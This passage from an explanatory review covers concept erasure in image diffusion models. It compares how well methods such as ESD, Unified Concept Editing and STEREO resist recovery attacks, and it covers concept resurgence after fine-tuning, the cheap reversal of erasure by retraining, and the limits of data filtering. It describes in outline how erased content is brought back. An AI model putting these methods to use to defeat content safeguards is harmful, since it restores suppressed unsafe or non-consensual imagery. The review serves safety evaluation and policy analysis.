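| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

When prompted with the concept's name, all seven methods appear to work. After the search, their scores range from 0.6% to 71.2%, and the three that resist it best also do the most harm to everything else. For comparison, the unedited model scored 78.0% when it completed its own pictures of these concepts. Unified Concept Editing lowers that score by about three points and STEREO by about 25. Lu and colleagues suggest that destroying a concept takes a more aggressive change to the model, which also distorts nearby concepts.

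These results show a trade-off, but they don't establish that it is unavoidable. ESD-u halved the recovery rate of ESD-x and lost only 0.9 points on unrelated concepts. Task vectors resisted the search as well as STEREO did and kept 7.6 points more. Most of these methods can be made stronger or weaker, but the study compares them at one setting each. For example, it trained ESD for 200 steps, while the designers had used a thousand. Varying the strength of every method might produce better compromises than any in the table.

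### Passing one test and failing another

The other tests rank the methods differently. In the next table, "added words" is the same search over extra prompt words that Zhang and colleagues used. In "started picture", the original model runs the first fifth of the steps and the erased model runs the rest. For "added noise", the team kept the ordinary prompt, made 24 pictures with different amounts of extra noise and scored the one most similar to the concept. The figures are again percentages of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased concept.

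| Method | Added words | Started picture | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| RECE | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| Task vectors | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| STEREO | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

A developer who tested RECE only with added words would see a 7.2% attack success rate and might publish the model, although the embedding search succeeds eight times as often. STEREO withstands both searches and the added noise, but when given part of a picture of the erased concept, it completes the picture about a fifth of the time. In some cases, added noise brought back a church that neither search had recovered. This is the study's best argument for using several tests, because a model can score well on one and badly on another that needs less skill.

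Some of the tests are more informative than others. In one, the erased model fills in the missing centre of a picture that the unedited model generated. A classifier recognised the concept between 61.7% and 69.1% of the time for every erasure method, even gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. But the classifier saw the whole picture, and about four fifths of it was the original image of the concept. A similarity score for the filled-in part alone separates the methods better, with 22.7 for STEREO, 25.9 for task vectors, 26.9 for Unified Concept Editing and 29.5 for the unedited model. The task-vector model could still complete a recognisable *Starry Night*. There is a similar doubt about the test in which the erased model finishes a picture started by the original model, since the original may already have sketched the object. The sceptic's objection to the 2023 search,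 that the test may supply the concept it is meant to detect, therefore applies to both of these tests. It applies less to the test that adds noise, because the noise contains no information about the concept, although picking the most similar of 24 pictures does favour recovery.

The May 2025 preprint of the study also includes a sketch of a proof that, with added noise, the probability of an erased concept returning is above zero. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, which is the point in dispute. With random noise, even a model trained without Van Gogh could in principle produce something like a Van Gogh, so "above zero" is a poor standard for judging erasure. The 2024 definition avoids this problem with its threshold ε.

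Lu and colleagues conclude on the study's website that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence of avoidance is strong for ESD and Unified Concept Editing, which failed nearly every test. Gradient ascent fits destruction best. It tends to replace the erased concept with the same thing each time, as the theory predicts, whereas ESD's substitutes vary. Task vectors and STEREO fall in between, and the team says the division isn't absolute. It describes two tendencies better than it sorts methods.

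### Other concepts and newer methods

The 2025 study covers ten objects and three painters, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It does not cover nudity, violence or real people, where a failed erasure could do the most harm.

An audit by Shi, Wei and colleagues, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), fills part of this gap. They tested ESD-x, ESD-u, Unified Concept Editing and three newer methods, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure, on 13 concepts, including nudity and copyrighted characters. Without changing the prompt or weights, they added a pattern measured in the original model to the erased model's internal signals during generation. Cats returned in 62% to 81% of pictures for five of the methods and in 10% for ESD-u. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% for the five methods tested on it. Random patterns of the same size seldom had any effect.

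Most styles and characters were harder to recover. Monet's style never came back, Van Gogh's did in at most 15% of pictures and Pikachu in at most 25%, although Seurat's dots returned in up to 94%. Shi and colleagues point out that a failure applies only to the pattern and strength they tried, so Monet's style may still be in these models. The successes may be overstated, because the added pattern comes from the original model and may itself supply the concept, some pictures contained only the concept's textures or parts, and the published figures are the better of two versions of the test. The audit shows that newer methods can share the old weakness, but it leaves out STEREO, task vectors and gradient ascent, so it doesn't show that the most robust methods do.

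Two studies cast doubt on erasure under other kinds of attack. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports that methods that work against text prompts have critical weaknesses when users supply learned embeddings or noise derived from an existing picture. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) finds that small changes to the weights often restore concepts erased by six methods, including MACE.

### What would ideal erasure remove?

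All these scores depend on agreement about what should be erased, and Lu and colleagues doubt that it exists. If a developer erases Van Gogh, should Edvard Munch's related style go too? Perhaps erasing Van Gogh should weaken Munch's style but not the reverse, and no current method offers that much control. The answer affects how to read the trade-off, because some of the measured damage to a neighbouring style might be what a living artist who asked for erasure would want. Worse images of churches would be harder to defend as part of erasing Van Gogh, and the team observed that kind of damage from both gradient ascent and STEREO.

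The 2025 study's ideal is that, after true destruction, a model should not produce the concept under any circumstances and should retain no knowledge of it. This is stricter than the 2024 measure, which allows rare successes and very complex inputs. It is also close to the "innocence" that Cohen and his co-authors had found insufficient for safety. The two positions are compatible, since a model could lose a concept completely and still assemble something unsafe from what is left. But Cohen's joint papers offer no single definition of success, because the 2024 paper measures how hard it is to get an unsafe picture out, while the 2025 study tests whether the concept is still there.

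Their tone has also softened. In 2023 Cohen and his co-authors wrote that post hoc erasure "provides a false sense of security". In 2024 they wrote that erasure methods "can provide" that false sense by filtering inputs. The 2025 preprint says that effective erasure can help prevent harmful, private or copyrighted pictures, but that such methods "are not a complete solution" and need care and oversight. Some of the change may be because the 2025 wording comes from a broader impact statement and two of ESD's designers were on the team. The change also fits the evidence, because by 2025 a few methods did resist most of the tests, though they did considerable damage to other pictures. The harsher wording still suits Unified Concept Editing, because a developer who tested it only by name would be reassured by a figure of 4.4%, which a search raises to 71.2%.

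## Can unlearning guarantee the safety of a model anyone can download?

Nearly all of these tests leave the edited weights as the developer published them, but someone who downloads a model can also change its weights. In the notation of the 2024 paper, where G(p) is the picture a model makes from input p and U is the set of unsafe pictures, a guarantee for an open-weight model would have to read

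P(G_θ+δ(p) ∈ U) ≤ ε, for every input p and every change δ to the weights θ

It would also have to hold against methods of finding p and δ that nobody has invented yet. Cohen and his co-authors had already said that no test can cover such methods.

Without a limit on δ, no model can meet this standard. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, θ*, are public, so a user with an edited copy can recover the original model by choosing δ = θ* − θ. Erasure therefore protects little once the unedited version is public. If the developer publishes only the edited version, a user can't do this but can still train the model on pictures of the missing concept. The same training would work on a model that had never seen the concept, so a safeguard in the weights could at most make restoring a concept as hard as teaching it from scratch.

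### Downloaded models and hosted models

The erasures in the 2023 test failed even though Pham and colleagues did not let the attacker retrain the model. Users of an open-weight model can retrain it, so erasure is even less reliable for those models.

The result is less decisive for a model that a company runs on its own servers. The search for embeddings needs the model's weights, and the user must feed the resulting numbers directly into the model. Users can't do either through a website that accepts only text. Ring-A-Bell and similar attacks still find text prompts that bring back erased concepts without any access to the model, so hosting doesn't stop every attack. But the company can screen prompts and pictures, close accounts and replace the model when someone finds a weakness.

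### Concepts that return by accident

Erasure can also fail without an attack. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the edited models on other pictures, as a developer might to improve a model or teach it something new. They found that erased concepts could return, which they called "concept resurgence".

The team tried seven erasure methods on four tasks: removing 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each model on randomly selected pictures of the same general kind as what had been erased. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for example, they used pictures of other celebrities. This is a narrower meaning of "unrelated" than the paper's summary suggests, but it is realistic, since people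 often fine-tune a model on the kind of picture they want from it.

The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures in which an automatic check found the erased content, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | none given |
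| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The celebrity results are the strongest evidence because the fine-tuning pictures didn't include the erased people, so they can't have taught the model their faces. The sceptic's objection to the 2023 search, that the example pictures might supply the concept, doesn't apply here. ESD must have left most of what the model knew about these celebrities in place.

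SalUn had barely removed the objects, so their return means little. Unified Concept Editing looks stable on unsafe content partly because it had failed to remove 64.9% of it. There is no figure for SDD because erasing unsafe content left that model unable to draw anything. On celebrities and objects, though, Unified Concept Editing erased the concepts well and they stayed erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that this is because it calculates its edit directly and maps a name onto something broader, such as "a person". MACE, which combines a direct calculation with fine-tuning, came second, but only 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures were enough to start bringing back celebrities it had erased.

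The team also noticed erased objects appearing when the prompt was for something else. A model with cars erased generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane. This happened with four of the seven methods, including Unified Concept Editing.

To explain resurgence, they analysed a much simpler diffusion model in which the prediction is just a matrix multiplied by the noisy picture. They assumed a perfect erasure and asked how strongly new training would push the weights back towards the erased concept. Their answer is

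push ≥ 2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

Here 1 − α is the share of noise in the picture and γ is the overlap between what the model learns from the new pictures and what it had lost. If 1 − α is 0.64 and γ is 0.25, the push is at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is "inevitable" whenever there is any overlap. The formula doesn't quite support that, because they define γ as the smallest overlap in any direction that the new pictures cover. If one of those directions has nothing to do with the erased concept, γ is zero, and so is the minimum push. The result may also not extend to real, nonlinear models, as they acknowledge, so the experiments are better evidence.

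### Retraining on purpose

*Erased or Dormant?* tested whether erasure can be deliberately reversed. In the May 2025 version, Ping Liu and Chi Zhang used ESD and Unified Concept Editing to erase ten kinds of object and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then retrained each edited model in two ways. The first reverses ESD by adding the concept's contribution to the training target instead of subtracting it. The second is DreamBooth, a popular technique for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures.

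A classifier recognised the objects in 74.88% of the unedited model's pictures, and in 0.48% after erasure with ESD. Running ESD backwards raised this to 76.68%, slightly above the original figure, while using DreamBooth instead raised it to 46.98%. For Unified Concept Editing, the figure was 11.24% after erasure, 48.80% after reversed ESD and 58.25% after DreamBooth. Accidental fine-tuning had hardly affected Unified Concept Editing's erasure, so resistance to accidental fine-tuning doesn't show that a method will resist fine-tuning aimed at the erased concept.

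Retraining took under seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang measured this on the cassette player, an odd choice because the classifier recognised only 6.75% of cassette players even in the unedited model's pictures. But every concept needed only a modest number of training steps.

These results establish that erasure is easy to reverse, which is mostly what matters to a user who wants the content. They are weaker evidence that the concepts lay "dormant" in the weights. DreamBooth trains the model on pictures of the concept, and the published equation for reversed ESD seems to take its target from the unedited model, which would copy the concept back in. Liu and Zhang didn't run the same retraining on a model that had never learned the concept, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the recovery came from what the erased model had retained.

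Other researchers have since accepted the basic finding. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) say that erased concepts are often suppressed rather than removed, and list several newer methods designed to withstand later fine-tuning.

### Is the answer to change the training?

In the press release from NYU Tandon, Chinmay Hegde said that safety "requires altering the model training itself" and can't come from fixes made afterwards. He thought it very unlikely that Brad Pitt, for example, could ever have his appearance erased from modern AI.

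In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Bogen, Cooper and colleagues agree about the fixes but doubt that changing the training would guarantee safety either. The group includes lawyers, policy researchers and computer scientists, among them David Bau, one of ESD's designers. They distinguish two goals that are often both called "unlearning". Removal means taking particular items out of the training data and retraining the model without them. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely. ESD and its successors are suppression, because the original model learned from the pictures. Bogen and colleagues say that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning.

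Removing a concept from the training data can also fail. A developer can delete a picture of Spider-Man, but a model learns the concept of Spider-Man from many pictures, including ones of people in Halloween costumes. If the developer deletes only the copyrighted images, the rest may be enough for the model to draw him, but deleting everything related to comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. And since a generative model is useful because it produces things that weren't in its training data, nobody can promise that it won't produce something that was deleted.

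Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because those pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney World. This is good evidence that filtering by licence misses things. It is weaker evidence about what a model can produce beyond its training data, since Mickey Mouse was in that data.

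The distinction matters in law because different complaints call for different remedies. Someone who objects that a company trained on their photographs without consent is asking for removal, and suppressing the output doesn't give them that. Someone who objects to what the model draws may be satisfied with suppression. There is some precedent for accepting suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that Google should hide certain search results from users in the relevant countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and not to expect perfect results. They add that open-weight models are a harder case, because a model can't enforce filters on prompts or outputs by itself, so whoever builds a service on it has to add them.

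Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, raise a problem that neither approach solves. Writing mainly about language models, they argue that a dangerous ability can come from combining harmless pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical may work out another from the ordinary chemistry it kept. Removing that chemistry too would ruin the model for legitimate users. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because the target is a specific piece of data. They also report that language models can relearn erased knowledge from small amounts of harmless, unrelated text, much as Suriyakumar and colleagues found with image models.

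By this reasoning, a painter's style or a celebrity's face is a better candidate for erasure than "unsafe content", which a model can assemble from many parts. The resurgence table roughly fits this. Before any fine-tuning, five of the six methods with a figure for unsafe content left more than 30% of it, while most nearly eliminated Iron Man.

### The case for erasing anyway

Developers of erasure methods mostly defend them as practical. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) presents erasure as more viable than retraining on cleaned data, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) calls it a "compelling alternative" that needs only light changes to a model. Retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered images took the equivalent of about 17 years on a single processor, while the fastest erasure methods take seconds.

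Erasure also still stops most ordinary requests, and even Suriyakumar and colleagues, who documented its failure under fine-tuning, call it a valuable tool.

The argument that erasure can be one layer of protection among several is stronger for hosted models than for downloaded ones. On a company's servers, a prompt filter, an edited model and an output filter can each block what the others miss. A user who downloads the model can delete the filters, leaving only the protections in the weights, which come from what the developer kept out of the training data and what it suppressed afterwards.

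According to *FlowErase-RL*, earlier erasure techniques are ineffective on Flux, the model family from Black Forest Labs. *VisualErase*, a method from October 2026, criticises robust methods for still basing their protection on prompts or embeddings associated with the erased concept. If so, those methods would not meet a guarantee that covers every input.

### Does filtering the training data work better?

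Early evidence on filtering was mixed. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced only 48% fewer pictures with exposed body parts than version 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues cautioned that such retraining is so expensive that it is hard to tell which changes in the data caused which changes in the model. Pham and colleagues cited research which found that standard filters had let many offensive pictures into LAION-400M, a common training collection.

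However, the 2023 search was much worse at producing concepts that were rare or absent in the training data. If that holds generally, a concept that a filter successfully keeps out of the training data is harder to produce than one that an edit suppresses, at least for a user who doesn't retrain the model.

Black Forest Labs says in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) that it removes several categories of nudity and pornography from its training pictures, along with known child sexual abuse material. One of its reasons is the problem Barez and colleagues describe, that a user might combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. After training, the company fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, which is post hoc erasure, though the company calls it something else.

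An outside firm, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 models before release with nearly 4,000 prompts, some with pictures to alter, and people judged the results. The tests covered sexual images of real people without their consent and child sexual abuse material. Black Forest Labs reports that fine-tuning cut failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The company filters its data before training, so those earlier versions had presumably already benefited from filtering, which evidently wasn't enough on its own.

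The company also says its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models. It published the rates relative to the worst model tested, so readers can't tell how often any model failed.

Black Forest Labs doesn't claim to guarantee safety. It writes that there are "no silver bullets", that it can't withdraw every copy of a model once a weakness is found, and that the evaluation couldn't directly measure how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning. It expects the safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing that a malicious user would need. That is reasonable, but the seven-minute reversals of ESD and Unified Concept Editing are a reason to measure how much fine-tuning the safeguards can withstand.

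Its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, also describes filtering before training and further measures for "residual risks". NVIDIA's card for a closely related model, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, warns that the model may produce offensive or inappropriate pictures and tells users to add their own filters and monitoring. That passes part of the responsibility to whoever runs the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues had asked who should be responsible if an erased concept returns when a user innocently fine-tunes a published model, but left the question open.

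Outsiders can do little to check the filtering. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2. In its summary of training data for the newer FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs (2026) says the image collection includes "safety-filtered" pictures.

In October 2026 the company released FLUX 3 Image Klein with the same combination of filtered data, fine-tuning and outside testing. Its announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026), says these measures make harmful content "progressively harder to elicit". It also describes the base version as "built for fine-tuning", with training tools available at launch, but gives no figures on whether the safeguards survive that fine-tuning.
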